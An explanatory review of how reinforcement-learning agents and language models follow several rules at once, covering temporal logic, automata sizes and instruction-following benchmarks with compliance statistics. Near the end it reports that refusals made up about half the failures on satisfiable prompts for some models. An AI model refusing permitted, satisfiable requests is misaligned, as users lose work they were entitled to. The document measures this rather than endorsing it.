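# Following several rules at once: reinforcement-learning agents and language models under combined constraints

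## Policies that take rules as input

An operator tells a warehouse robot to deliver a crate to the loading bay, stay out of the red zone, and visit the blue zone on the way. A user asks a chatbot for a three-paragraph answer that avoids the word "significant" and cites two sources. Each request is a set of rules, which are conditions that the robot's path or the chatbot's text either meets or fails. The person wants all of them met in the same attempt. A robot that delivers the crate by driving through the red zone has failed, and so has a chatbot that writes three good paragraphs but cites only one source.

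Both systems were built to take rules as input, alongside the sensor readings or the user's question, so the rules can change from one request to the next. Researchers want to know whether such systems comply less as the number of rules grows, why that happens if it does, and whether a system trained on some combinations of rules can follow others. Work on the robot's side of the problem comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The field's basic definitions also fit the chatbot.

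### States, actions, reward and value

At each moment the robot is in some state, which covers its position, its battery charge and whether it is carrying the crate. It takes an action, such as moving north, and the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. The resulting sequence is a trajectory, and the set-up is a Markov decision process (MDP). In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto define a policy as a function that gives the probability of each possible action in every state, usually written π(a | s).

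The value function V(s) is the total future reward that the agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows its policy, and Q(s, a) is the same quantity when the agent takes action a first. Designers often add a discount γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward arriving k steps from now is multiplied by γ^(k−1). Suppose the robot earns 1 on delivery and nothing otherwise, and that from its present state it has a 0.8 probability of delivering on the tenth step and otherwise never delivers. With γ = 0.9, the value of that state is 0.8 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.31. With γ = 1, it is 0.8. In general, when the only reward is a 1 for success and there is no discount, the value is the probability of success.

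Sutton and Barto stress in their opening chapter, *Introduction*, that an agent should choose actions by their value rather than their immediate reward. The long route around the red zone gives no reward for many steps but may still be the best one.

They also require the state to include everything about the past that affects the future. For an agent under rules, the state must therefore include some record of progress. A robot at the door of the loading bay, for example, has to know whether it has already visited the blue zone, and it can't tell this from its position alone.

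### One network for many goals

A textbook policy is trained for one reward function. For a robot with a hundred possible destinations, an engineer could train a hundred value functions. An earlier design called Horde did something similar, with many separate value functions learning from one shared stream of experience. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) replaces the collection with a single universal value function approximator (UVFA), V(s, g; θ), where g is the goal and θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. A policy that takes the same two inputs, π(a | s, g), is a goal-conditioned policy. In the simplest version, the goal is a state, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for entering it.

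Like a goal in this sense, a rule changes the reward but not the environment. Adding "stay out of the red zone" changes only which trajectories count as successes.

Schaul and colleagues argue that one network can handle goals it has never seen because goals have structure, just as states do. From the far end of the warehouse, two neighbouring loading bays have almost the same value as goals, so a network that has learned about one has most of what it needs for the other. In one design that builds in this structure, one subnetwork turns the state into a short vector, a second does the same for the goal, and a simple operation such as a dot product combines the two vectors into a value. To train it, they arrange the known values in a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal, leaving many cells empty. They then find a short vector for every row and column such that the products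 reproduce the filled cells, and train the subnetworks to output those vectors. The products also predict values for the empty cells, which represent pairs of states and goals that the agent never met together.

Schaul and colleagues test interpolation and extrapolation separately. In their interpolation test, the training goals are a random half of all possible goals, so a new goal is usually close to some training goals. In their extrapolation test, the training goals all lie in three rooms of a maze and the new ones lie in the fourth. They expect interpolation to work because similar goals have similar features and the training set covers the whole space. For extrapolation, training must already have included the fourth room's locations as states, and the network must describe states and goals with the same features. Interpolation and extrapolation are harder to distinguish for rules,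 since it is not obvious which combinations of rules are close to each other.

### From a goal to a set of rules

Schaul and colleagues allow the goal g in a UVFA to be a single state, a set of states, a continuous region or an arbitrary reward function written as a vector. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, treats goals just as broadly but notes that many systems use states as goals.

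*Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares, 2026) describes a problem with defining a goal as a complete state. If the task is to put a cube in a certain place, success also requires the robot arm, the gripper and all the velocities to match the reference, even though the task concerns only the cube. The paper's solution is to give the policy another input, a string of zeros and ones that marks which variables count. With four variables (cube x, cube y, cube angle, gripper opening), 1100 specifies the cube's position, 1110 its position and angle, and 1111 all four variables. The network's weights stay the same for every string.

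Under exact matching, each extra 1 adds a condition and shrinks the set of states that count as success. For continuous control, however, Vélez García and colleagues average the squared error over the marked variables and compare that average with a tolerance, so a miss on one variable can be offset by accuracy on the others. Ensuring that every condition is met requires testing each one separately.

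In *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL*, Ståhlberg and Geffner (2025) represent states and goals as sets of atoms, which are elementary facts such as "crate 4 is in bay 2". The atoms in a goal are the facts to bring about, so adding atoms makes the goal more demanding.

Lists of this sort describe the state that the agent should reach, but two of the robot's three rules are about what happens on the way there. The robot must stay out of the red zone for the whole trip and visit the blue zone at some point before the delivery. To state these rules, the second input needs a way to express time.

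### Rules about time: linear temporal logic

Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, proposed temporal reasoning as a way to prove that computer programs behave correctly. Reinforcement-learning researchers have since borrowed the resulting language, linear temporal logic (LTL), to write instructions for agents. Its smallest parts are propositions, basic facts that are true or false at each moment, such as *red* for "the robot is in the red zone". The connectives "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬) join them in the usual way. Three temporal operators do most of the remaining work:

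- F p, "eventually p": p is true now or at some later moment. F *delivered* means that the crate arrives sooner or later.
- G p, "always p": p is true at every moment from now on. G ¬*red* means that the robot never enters the red zone.
- p U q, "p until q": q becomes true at some moment, and p is true at every moment before that. ¬*delivered* U *blue* means that the robot does call at the blue zone and does not deliver the crate before it has done so.

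The operators have their everyday meanings, which once caused confusion. In a note on his paper *‘Sometime’ is Sometimes ‘Not Never’*, Leslie Lamport recalls that most computer scientists took "not always true" to mean "might possibly become false". In Pnueli's logic, it means that the statement does become false at some point. A formula applies only to the sequence of moments that actually happens, so a robot that nearly strays into the red zone has still kept its rule.

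The operator's whole request is now one line: F *delivered* ∧ G ¬*red* ∧ (¬*delivered* U *blue*).

The formula mentions *red*, while the robot's state consists of coordinates and sensor readings. A labelling function L connects the two by mapping each state to the set of propositions that are true in it. Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, assume that this function is known in advance. Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021), in *LTL2Action*, compare it to a collection of event detectors whose input also includes the agent's latest action. Suppose a trip passes through four states with the labels {}, {*blue*}, {} and {*delivered*}. The robot has visited the blue zone and then delivered the crate, and no label so far contains *red*. If the third label had been {*red*}, the request would have failed at that step,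 whatever the robot did afterwards.

The formula and the labels determine whether the agent has succeeded, so a program can compute the reward. Vaezipoor and colleagues give a reward of 1 when the formula is satisfied, −1 when it is violated, and 0 until either happens. A single step can violate G ¬*red*, but no finite trip can confirm it, because standard LTL is defined over infinite sequences. A designer who wants the robot to receive its reward on delivery can write ¬*red* U *delivered* instead, or use the variant of LTL for finite sequences.

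Replacing the goal in a goal-conditioned policy with a formula φ gives a rule-conditioned policy, π(a | s, φ), a single policy that accepts different rules without retraining. Each training episode draws a new formula from some distribution. Jackermeier and colleagues define the aim as maximising the probability that the trajectory satisfies the formula, averaged over that distribution. A system can track progress by rewriting the formula as the agent completes parts of it, or by using an automaton, a small machine whose current state shows what is still to be done.

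### An instructed language model as a rule-conditioned policy

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) and *Hista and Numca* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) both treat this process as an MDP, which corresponds to the robot's MDP as follows.

| | Warehouse robot | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| State | position, load, sensor readings | the prompt and the text so far |
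| Action | a movement | the next token |
| Effect of an action | a new physical state, not always predictable | the token joins the text, with certainty |
| Form of the rules | a formula | sentences in the prompt |
| Reward | when the formula is satisfied or violated | when the text ends |

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, call the model a goal-conditioned policy, with the instruction as the goal and the user's query plus the text so far as the state. Chen and colleagues count the instruction as part of the state, and Vaezipoor and colleagues also include the formula in the state when they prove their formal results. The choice makes little difference because the policy has the same information either way.

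The concept of value also applies to text generation. Chen and colleagues define the value of a partial text as the expected final reward if the model continues writing. If the reward is 1 when the finished answer follows every rule and 0 otherwise, the value is the probability that the finished answer will follow every rule. Once the word "significant" appears in the first paragraph, the value is zero for the rest of the answer, however good the rest is. After two paragraphs that break no rule but contain no citation, the value is still above zero as long as the model has some chance of citing both sources in the third.

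*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) argues that the raw scores a model assigns to possible next tokens always form an optimal Q-function for some reward, in a version of reinforcement learning that also rewards a degree of randomness. This makes it legitimate to describe language models in terms of values, but it doesn't show that a trained model contains a value function for the rules in its prompt, because even a model that ignored every instruction would be optimal for some reward.

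A prompt can give a language model rules, as a formula does for a reinforcement-learning agent, but the model must be trained to follow them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on how developers train language models, gives the example of a model fresh from pretraining that is asked "What is the capital of France?" The model may continue with more questions about capitals, because that is a plausible way for such a text to go on. After developers fine-tune it on pairs of instructions and responses, it answers "Paris".

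### Where the two kinds of system differ

Unlike a sentence, a formula has one fixed meaning. The chatbot's request, for example, leaves unclear whether "cites two sources" allows three and whether a heading counts as a paragraph. Jackermeier and colleagues also value formal instructions because a program can derive the reward from them and because their syntax shows how the parts of a task fit together. Vaezipoor and colleagues object that with ordinary language, someone has to build a large set of instructions and matching reward functions by hand for every environment. But formal language covers less. The robot can only receive rules about things for which somebody has built a detector, and there is no detector for driving considerately, whereas a chatbot instructed in ordinary language can at least attempt a warm tone.

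The systems also differ in how much of a rule's meaning they have to learn. For the robot, the labelling function fixes what *red* refers to, but Jackermeier and colleagues point out that the policy in *LTL2Action* still has to learn what the temporal operators require. A language model has to learn all of this from data. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (2018) describes an intermediate case. A reward model learns what an instruction means from expert examples of completed tasks, while a policy learns to carry it out. One instruction is to build an L-like shape from red blocks, which many different arrangements satisfy. A known labelling function makes it less likely that a system will misread a rule. When a language model breaks one rule out of five, it may have misread that rule, or it may have read it correctly but failed to follow it together with the other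 four.

A policy can take ordinary language as input without a learned standard of success. *SPRINT* (2023) trains a policy π(a | s, z) and a matching Q(s, a, z), where z is a sentence. In *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026), a robot policy receives a text prompt, but the reward depends only on whether the robot completes the task. Opening the drawer earns 1 whether the prompt was "open the drawer" or "pull the handle toward you".

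The two kinds of system differ most in how they are trained. An agent that takes formulas gets a reward for each formula it practises. A language model learns mostly by predicting text, then from instruction-response pairs, and often from a reward after that. In the standard method that Rafailov and colleagues describe, that reward comes from people's comparisons between whole responses. It doesn't score each rule separately, so a pleasant answer that breaks one rule could well score higher than a stiff one that follows them all. The designer of the formula agent also chose the distribution of training formulas and can check whether a given combination was included. Nobody can list every combination of rules in a large share of the world's public text, so it is much harder to establish that a combination is new to a language model trained on it.

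## What it means for several rules to hold together

The requests to the warehouse robot and the chatbot both join several rules with "and". A single rule divides all possible behaviours into acceptable and unacceptable ones. For the robot, a behaviour is a trajectory, and whether it satisfies a formula depends only on the labels it produces. In *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026) call the set of label sequences that satisfy a formula φ the language of φ, and write it [φ]. For the chatbot, a behaviour is a finished text. The rule "avoid the word 'significant'" corresponds to the set of all texts without that word.

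A conjunction accepts only the behaviours that all its rules accept. For two rules, [φ₁ ∧ φ₂] = [φ₁] ∩ [φ₂], and for k rules the acceptable set is the intersection of k sets. The order of the rules doesn't affect what counts as success. Adding a rule can shrink the acceptable set but can't enlarge it. The set stays the same if the other rules already imply the new one, as when someone adds a limit of 100 words to a limit of 80.

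The size of the acceptable set is a poor guide to difficulty. "Reply with the word 'yes' and nothing else" allows only one text but is easy to follow. Infinitely many texts avoid a given letter of the alphabet, yet the fifteen language models tested in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) avoided the letter in only 47% of trials, even when that was the only rule.

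### Three meanings of "and"

In a temporal formula, the position of ∧ matters:

- F (*blue* ∧ *green*) requires the robot to be in both zones at the same moment, so it is possible only where the zones overlap.
- F *blue* ∧ F *green* requires a visit to each zone, in either order and with any amount of time between them.
- F *blue* ∧ G ¬*red* combines something to achieve once with something to avoid throughout.

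The formula F (*blue* ∧ *green*) is one rule with a two-part condition, while the other two are conjunctions of separate rules. Any trajectory that satisfies F (*blue* ∧ *green*) also satisfies F *blue* ∧ F *green*, but the converse does not hold in general. With "always", however, G (a ∧ b) means the same as G a ∧ G b. In text, likewise, "mention solar and wind power in one sentence" is stricter than "mention solar power and mention wind power".

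In ordinary speech, "and" can also suggest an order. *Visit the blue zone and the green zone* might mean visiting blue first. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (2019), a catalogue of common robot tasks, distinguishes four versions of such a request. A plain visit leaves the order open. A sequenced visit requires going to green after blue, but allows an earlier trip to green. An ordered visit forbids that earlier trip, and a strict ordered visit also forbids returning to blue before going to green.

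| Zones visited, in order | Visit | Sequenced | Ordered | Strict ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| green, blue | yes | no | no | no |
| green, blue, green | yes | yes | no | no |
| blue, yellow, blue, green | yes | yes | yes | no |
| blue, green | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The plain visit is F *blue* ∧ F *green*, and the sequenced visit is F (*blue* ∧ F *green*). Adding the rule ¬*green* U *blue* to either one gives the ordered visit. An ordering requirement can therefore be written as one more rule in a conjunction, like ¬*delivered* U *blue* in the robot's original request.

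### Chains, conditions and nesting

Requests to language models have a similar variety. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, built a test called ComplexBench from 1,150 instructions and sorted them by how their constraints fit together. They define four composition types:

- **Single:** the output has to satisfy one constraint.
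- **And:** it has to satisfy several at once. An example is a news summary in bullet points and within 100 words.
- **Chain:** it has to complete several tasks in sequence, each with its own constraints. An example is an introduction to the *Mona Lisa* that gives the year of creation, then the background, then the painting's impact.
- **Selection:** a condition decides which constraints apply. An example is a description of a painting that should be in English if the painting contains an animal and in Chinese otherwise.

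The types can nest, so that a branch of a Selection may contain a Chain or another Selection.

Logically, a Selection is a conjunction of conditional rules: (animal → English) ∧ (no animal → Chinese). The *Mona Lisa* contains no animal, so the first conditional holds whatever language the model uses, and only the second restricts the answer. Counting both as active rules would overstate how many constraints the model has to satisfy. A Chain is harder to separate into independent rules, because a later task may depend on the output of an earlier one. If the instruction is to summarise an article and then translate the summary, a grader needs to see the summary to judge the translation.

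ComplexBench accounts for these dependencies. Each instruction comes with yes-or-no questions about the response, and a "no" on one task in a Chain changes the answers for all later tasks to "no". If the model chooses the wrong branch of a Selection, every question about that branch also counts as "no". If a model fails only the first of three tasks in a Chain, with one question per task, ComplexBench scores it zero instead of the two thirds that a plain average would give.

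Under this method GPT-4, the best model in the 2024 tests, scored 0.88 on And, 0.77 on both Chain and Selection, and 0.68 on instructions that combined Chain with Selection. Even on the simplest Selection instructions it scored lower (0.82) than on And, although they had about two constraints on average and And had four, so a larger number of constraints can't explain the lower score on Selection. The scoring may explain part of the difference, since one early mistake loses several points in a Chain or a Selection but only one in an And.

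When Wen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the parts of each Chain and Selection instruction one at a time over several rounds of conversation, its overall score fell from 0.68 to 0.65. They suspect errors accumulated from round to round.

Conditional rules also need a different kind of test, because a model that always answers in Chinese will pass the *Mona Lisa* example. Wen and colleagues grouped instructions that were identical except for the condition. For instance, one version replaced the *Mona Lisa* with a painting of a galloping horse. A model passed a group only if it got every version completely right. For nested Selections, GPT-4 passed 14.9% of the groups.

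Many tests of language models leave these structures out. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025) compares several benchmarks by composition type and lists only And for IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose constraints a program can check. Vasileva also uses pure conjunctions. Conjunctions are right for testing whether compliance falls as rules accumulate, but they don't cover everything people ask for. Wen and colleagues sampled 300 everyday and 300 professional instructions from a chat service with over a million daily users, and the professional ones included Selections and nested structures.

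### How much an agent has to remember

Two conjunctions with the same number of rules can require very different amounts of memory. The difference appears in the number of states in their automata, since each state represents a situation the agent has to tell apart from the others.

The automaton for F *blue* has two states, "not yet visited" and "visited". The automaton for G ¬*red* also has two, "no violation so far" and "violated". *Compositional Automata Embeddings for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard way to combine automata, which is to run them side by side. The combined automaton accepts when both originals accept, and each of its states is a pair of states, one from each original. Automata with m and n states therefore combine into one with up to m × n states.

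Often many of these states can merge. For example, running the automata for the prohibitions G ¬a and G ¬b side by side gives four states. Three of them contain a violation, which no later action can undo, so they merge into one. The result is the automaton for the single rule G ¬(a ∨ b). A hundred such prohibitions would still need only two states.

Things to achieve in any order do not merge in this way. If the robot has to visit the blue, green and yellow zones, its request is F *blue* ∧ F *green* ∧ F *yellow*, and the automaton must record which zones it has already visited:

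- none: one state
- exactly one zone: three states (blue, green, yellow)
- exactly two zones: three states (blue and green, blue and yellow, green and yellow)
- all three zones: one state

That makes eight states, or 2³, and no two of them can merge. Going to green and then yellow completes the request for a robot that has visited only blue, but a robot that has visited only green would still need to visit blue. Any two different records differ in at least one zone, so some route completes the request from one but not the other. With n zones, the automaton needs 2ⁿ states.

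A fixed order gives the agent less to track. For the sequenced visit F (*blue* ∧ F (*green* ∧ F *yellow*)), the agent only needs to track how far along the sequence it is.

| Request | States for n = 3 | States for n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| avoid n zones | 2 | 2 |
| visit n zones in sequence | 4 | 11 |
| visit n zones in any order | 8 | 1,024 |

The robot's original request mixes these types. The automata for F *delivered*, G ¬*red* and ¬*delivered* U *blue* have two, two and three states, which gives twelve combinations. Only four situations matter: the robot has not yet visited the blue zone, has visited it but still has the crate, has finished both jobs, or has broken a rule.

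Yalcinkaya and colleagues give the policy a list of small automata instead of building one large automaton. Ten visits then take ten automata with two states each, or 20 states in all instead of 1,024. The list is a much shorter description of the task, but the ten current states can still occur in 1,024 combinations, and the policy has to act sensibly in any combination it encounters.

Rewriting the formula as the agent goes along has the same advantage. To update a conjunction, Abate and colleagues update each part separately and join the results. After a visit to blue, F *blue* ∧ F *green* ∧ F *yellow* becomes F *green* ∧ F *yellow*. A single trial passes through only a few of the possible states. In one family of tasks on a small grid, with eight rules about how to react to certain events, the full automaton had 300 states on average, but their agent needed to construct about three per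 trial.

A language model faces a milder version of the memory problem, because it has access to every word already written. If the prompt requires the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind", the prompt and the text so far show which are missing, though the model still has to work this out as it writes. The number of rules is also a poor guide to how much must be tracked. A program checking for a hundred forbidden words only has to remember whether any of them has appeared, while a program checking the single rule that no word may appear twice has to remember every word used so far.

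### Rules that depend on the same feature

Text rules often interact because they constrain the same property of the text. Vasileva uses a pool of 36 rule types, each with its own verifier, a program that checks whether a response followed the rule. Three of the types fix the number of sentences. One specifies the number directly. Another requires the sentences' first letters to spell a given word, so DREAM requires five sentences. The third does the same with the first letter of each sentence's last word. If a prompt's rules of these types require five sentences, a response with six breaks all of them.

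Other rules limit the number of sentences less directly. If a text must have three paragraphs with at least two sentences each, it needs at least six sentences, so it can't also spell DREAM with one sentence per letter.

Sometimes the conflict appears only when three rules meet. One of Vasileva's examples asks for exactly 50 words, exactly six sentences, and at least ten words in every sentence. Six sentences of ten words already make 60. Yet any two of these rules are compatible:

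- Fifty words can form six sentences, if some are short.
- Six sentences can have ten words each, if the text may run to 60.
- Fifty words can form five sentences of ten.

Each pair of acceptable sets overlaps, but no text lies in all three. Checking the rules two at a time would miss the problem.

### When no behaviour satisfies every rule

A conjunction is unsatisfiable when its acceptable set is empty. Some formulas are unsatisfiable in every environment. For example, F *red* ∧ G ¬*red* requires the robot both to enter the red zone and never to enter it. A program can detect such a contradiction by checking whether the formula's automaton accepts at least one sequence.

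Methods that need less computation can miss a contradiction between rules. To estimate how close an agent is to finishing, Abate and colleagues use a score called trueness, which treats each temporal part of a formula as an independent true-or-false variable and computes the share of combinations that make the whole formula true. F *red* ∧ G ¬*red* is contradictory, but it scores 0.25 because one of the four combinations makes both parts true. A satisfiable conjunction of two such parts gets the same score. Abate and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and consider the score a good approximation for formulas that occur in practice.

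Other requests are impossible only in certain environments. The formula F (*blue* ∧ *green*) is logically consistent, but a robot can't satisfy it in a warehouse where the two zones are ten metres apart, and you can't tell this from the formula alone.

Contradictions quickly become common as more rules are drawn at random. Vasileva built prompts by drawing k rules from the pool of 36 and discarding combinations that a program found incompatible, which were about 32% of them at k = 4 and 98% at k = 12. The share rises mainly because the number of pairs, k(k − 1)/2, grows much faster than the number of rules, and one conflicting pair makes the whole set impossible to satisfy. If each pair conflicted independently with probability p, the share of impossible sets would be 1 − (1 − p)^(k(k−1)/2). Setting p to 6.2%, which reproduces the figure for four rules, also gives values close to all the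 other rejection rates.

| Rules (k) | Pairs | Share rejected | Share expected if 6.2% of pairs conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 32% | 32% |
| 6 | 15 | 61% | 62% |
| 8 | 28 | 82% | 83% |
| 10 | 45 | 94% | 94% |
| 12 | 66 | 98% | 99% |

These percentages come from one pool of unusually exacting rules, many of them about sentence or word counts. Some rejections also reflect the limits of the verifiers. For instance, the program never combines a numbered list with a rule about which numbers may appear, because the verifier would count the list's own numbering. Prompts that people write for a purpose presumably contain contradictions less often than random draws do. The filter also affects tests of language models, because the 2% of twelve-rule sets that pass it are unrepresentative and contain fewer of the rules that conflict with many others.

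### What systems do with impossible requests

Most agents that follow formulas cannot detect that they are attempting something impossible. GenZ-LTL, the system introduced in *One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025), uses a time limit to do this. It breaks a formula into subgoals and pursues them in turn. Each subgoal pairs a condition to reach with conditions to avoid on the way. If the agent does not reach a subgoal within the time limit, it switches to the best remaining alternative. The limit is the largest number of steps that a subgoal took after training converged, multiplied by a scaling factor. Because the agent avoided the prohibited conditions during the failed attempt, the attempt does not prevent it from completing the rest of the task.

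To test this, Guo and colleagues used the formula ¬*yellow* U ((*blue* ∧ *green*) ∨ *magenta*). The agent had to avoid yellow until it reached either a place that was both blue and green or a magenta zone. The first option was impossible because the blue and green zones never overlapped. But those zones were closer to the agent than the magenta one, so its value functions usually rated the first option higher. Earlier systems got stuck pursuing it, while GenZ-LTL gave up on it after a time limit and went to magenta.

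The switch works because the formula contains an "or". If the request had been F (*blue* ∧ *green*) alone, the agent would have had no alternative and would have reported failure. Guo and colleagues point out that such a report doesn't prove that the request is unsatisfiable. The agent pursues one subgoal at a time without planning ahead, so it may go through a one-way gate to fetch the nearest crate and then be unable to reach the blue zone, even though another route might have worked. An agent that can restart in the same environment could try every sequence of subgoals. If it can't restart, it can't determine in advance whether the request is possible unless the dynamics of the environment are known.

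A language model given contradictory rules can still produce a text, but the text will break at least one of them. Vasileva wrote 444 prompts that were provably impossible to satisfy and gave them to the same fifteen models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus. One prompt banned the letter "e" and required the word "telephone". No response passed every check, as expected, but the models were consistent about which rule they broke. The table shows how often they followed each rule in a contradictory pair, and how often they followed the same type of rule when it was the only one in a prompt.

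| Contradictory pair | Kept in impossible prompts | Kept when alone |
|---|---|---|
| include certain words / avoid a letter they contain | 73–100% / 0–7% | 98% / 47% |
| use no digits / include whole numbers with a given sum | 84–91% / 0% | 99% / 49% |
| use no digits / include correct equations | 84–91% / 4% | 99% / 88% |
| alternate short and long sentences / make sentences steadily longer or shorter | 56% / 7% | 87% / 52% |

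The pattern also held when the prompt included two to six additional compatible rules. The models kept the required words 82–89% of the time but avoided the forbidden letter 0–4% of the time.

Vasileva describes these results as priorities: models prefer including a specific word to avoiding a letter, and leaving something out to putting something in. But models may just be succeeding at the easier rule, which would explain much of the table more simply. In every pair, the rule they usually kept is also the one they keep more often when it stands alone. The equations are the best evidence that priorities also play a part, because models handle equations well in isolation (88%) but almost always drop them when the prompt forbids digits.

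Vasileva finds two cases surprising. When a prompt required each sentence to begin with the last word of the one before, and also required every word to be different, models followed the linking rule 62% of the time and the uniqueness rule 2% of the time. When a prompt banned the letter "r" and asked for a ranking of animals whose names all contain it, models gave the ranking 33% of the time and followed the ban 7% of the time. Vasileva suggests that models keep to the instruction that took more planning, because compliance with the linking rule falls quickly in prompts with many rules. But in isolation, models also follow the linking rule more often than the uniqueness rule (86% against 47%) and the ranking instruction more often than the letter ban (65% against 47%). Each case rests on only three prompts.

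In 389 of the impossible prompts, the conflict involved more than two rules. Models usually followed the easy rules in these prompts too. They avoided a forbidden word at least 90% of the time but hit an exact character count at most 7% of the time.

A model can also decline to answer, but a refusal, like GenZ-LTL's report of failure, doesn't prove that the rules can't be satisfied together. On prompts that could be satisfied, refusals made up about half of the failures for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro, 17% for GPT-5.5, and under 1% for the Llama models.

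## Measuring compliance with all the rules

An answer fails the request whether it breaks one rule out of five or all five. But an answer that breaks only one is much closer to what the user wanted, so researchers usually report two rates for the same trials.

### Two rates

Suppose a system attempts m requests with k rules each. Let s_ij be 1 if its attempt at request i follows rule j, and 0 otherwise.

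- **Per-rule rate** = (1/mk) Σ_i Σ_j s_ij, the share of individual rules kept.
- **Full-compliance rate** = (1/m) Σ_i (s_i1 × s_i2 × … × s_ik), the share of trials that keep every rule. One zero among the factors makes the whole product zero.

*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) calls the two rates instruction-level and prompt-level accuracy, while *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls them constraint-level and task-level pass rates.

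If ten chatbot answers are each checked against five rules, and five of the 50 checks fail, the per-rule rate is 0.9. The full-compliance rate is also 0.9 if one answer broke all five rules, but it is 0.5 if five answers each broke one.

Researchers should compare the per-rule rate with the full-compliance rate only at a fixed number of rules per prompt, k. If the number varies and they average over all checks, a prompt with twelve rules counts twelve times towards the per-rule rate but once towards the full-compliance rate.

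### What one rate implies about the other

Let p_j be the share of trials that satisfy rule j, out of k rules. Full compliance, the share of trials that satisfy every rule, can't exceed the smallest p_j, because those trials all satisfy the rule that is broken most often. Rule j fails in a share 1 − p_j of trials, so the share with at least one failure is at most Σ(1 − p_j), which it reaches when no two failures fall in the same trial. Full compliance is therefore at least 1 − Σ(1 − p_j), which equals Σp_j − (k − 1), or zero if that number is negative.

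Statisticians call the lower limit the Bonferroni inequality. *Feasibility Determination for Subjective Probability Constraints* (2026), a paper on comparing simulated systems, applies the inequality when the simulations share random numbers and multiplies the probabilities when they run independently.

The probability of keeping two rules is the probability of keeping the first, p₁, times the probability of keeping the second in trials that keep the first. If the rules are independent, the latter is just p₂, the overall rate for the second rule. For k independent rules, the probability of keeping them all is p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k, or p^k if every rate is p. With two rules, the true probability equals the product p₁ × p₂ plus the covariance of the two outcomes, as *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) points out in a discussion of systems built from several parts. If the system tends to keep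 both rules or neither, the covariance is positive and the product is too low.

| Rate for each rule | Rules | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

A developer who wants all ten rules followed in 90% of cases needs a compliance rate of about 99% for each rule if failures are independent, since 0.9^(1/10) is 0.9895. Dependence between failures matters little at that rate, because ten rules at 99% each guarantee full compliance in at least 90% of cases. It matters much more at 90% per rule, where full compliance can be anywhere from 0% to 90%.

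Raising the average rate to the power k is a further simplification that overestimates full compliance when some rules are much harder than others. If a system always follows four rules and follows the fifth half the time, its average rate is 0.9, which gives an estimate of 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, but its full-compliance rate is 0.5.

### Adding rules while the task stays the same

In many benchmarks, prompts with more rules also have different tasks, so a lower score may be due to the task rather than the number of rules. Harada and colleagues built two tests that hold the task fixed.

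ManyIFEval uses 15 of the 25 kinds of rule in IFEval, covering things like keywords, length, letter case and punctuation. It leaves out rules that were hard to combine with others, such as a required output language, and rules that models rarely followed even alone. Each of its 216 writing tasks has ten prompts, with one to ten compatible rules, for 2,160 prompts in all. One prompt asks for a blog post about sleeping well, with exactly two bullet points, at least six uses of the letter m, two placeholders in square brackets, at least 400 words, and neither "reason" nor "review". GPT-4o's answer broke the bullet-point rule by including at least four.

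StyleMBPP does the same for code. It combines each of 500 short Python problems with one to six style rules, for a total of 3,000 prompts. The rules require a licence notice, two-space indentation, a description of each function, a certain way of writing comparisons, lines of at most 79 characters, and variable names of at least three characters. Programs check every rule, and test cases check whether the code works.

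The ten models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are no guide to current ones. The relation between the two rates is more informative. These are some of the ManyIFEval results, with the ten-rule per-rule rate raised to the tenth power in the last column:

| Model | Per-rule, k = 1 | Per-rule, k = 10 | Full, k = 5 | Full, k = 10 | Product, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high effort) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
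| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Full compliance fell for every model as rules were added, but not always for the same reason. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-72B both scored 0.95 with one rule. If they had kept following each rule at that rate and their failures were independent, they would have scored 0.60 with ten rules. Claude's per-rule rate hardly changed, so most of its fall to 0.48 came from having more rules to fail. Qwen fell to 0.02 because it also became much worse at following individual rules. Full compliance scores alone would not distinguish these two causes.

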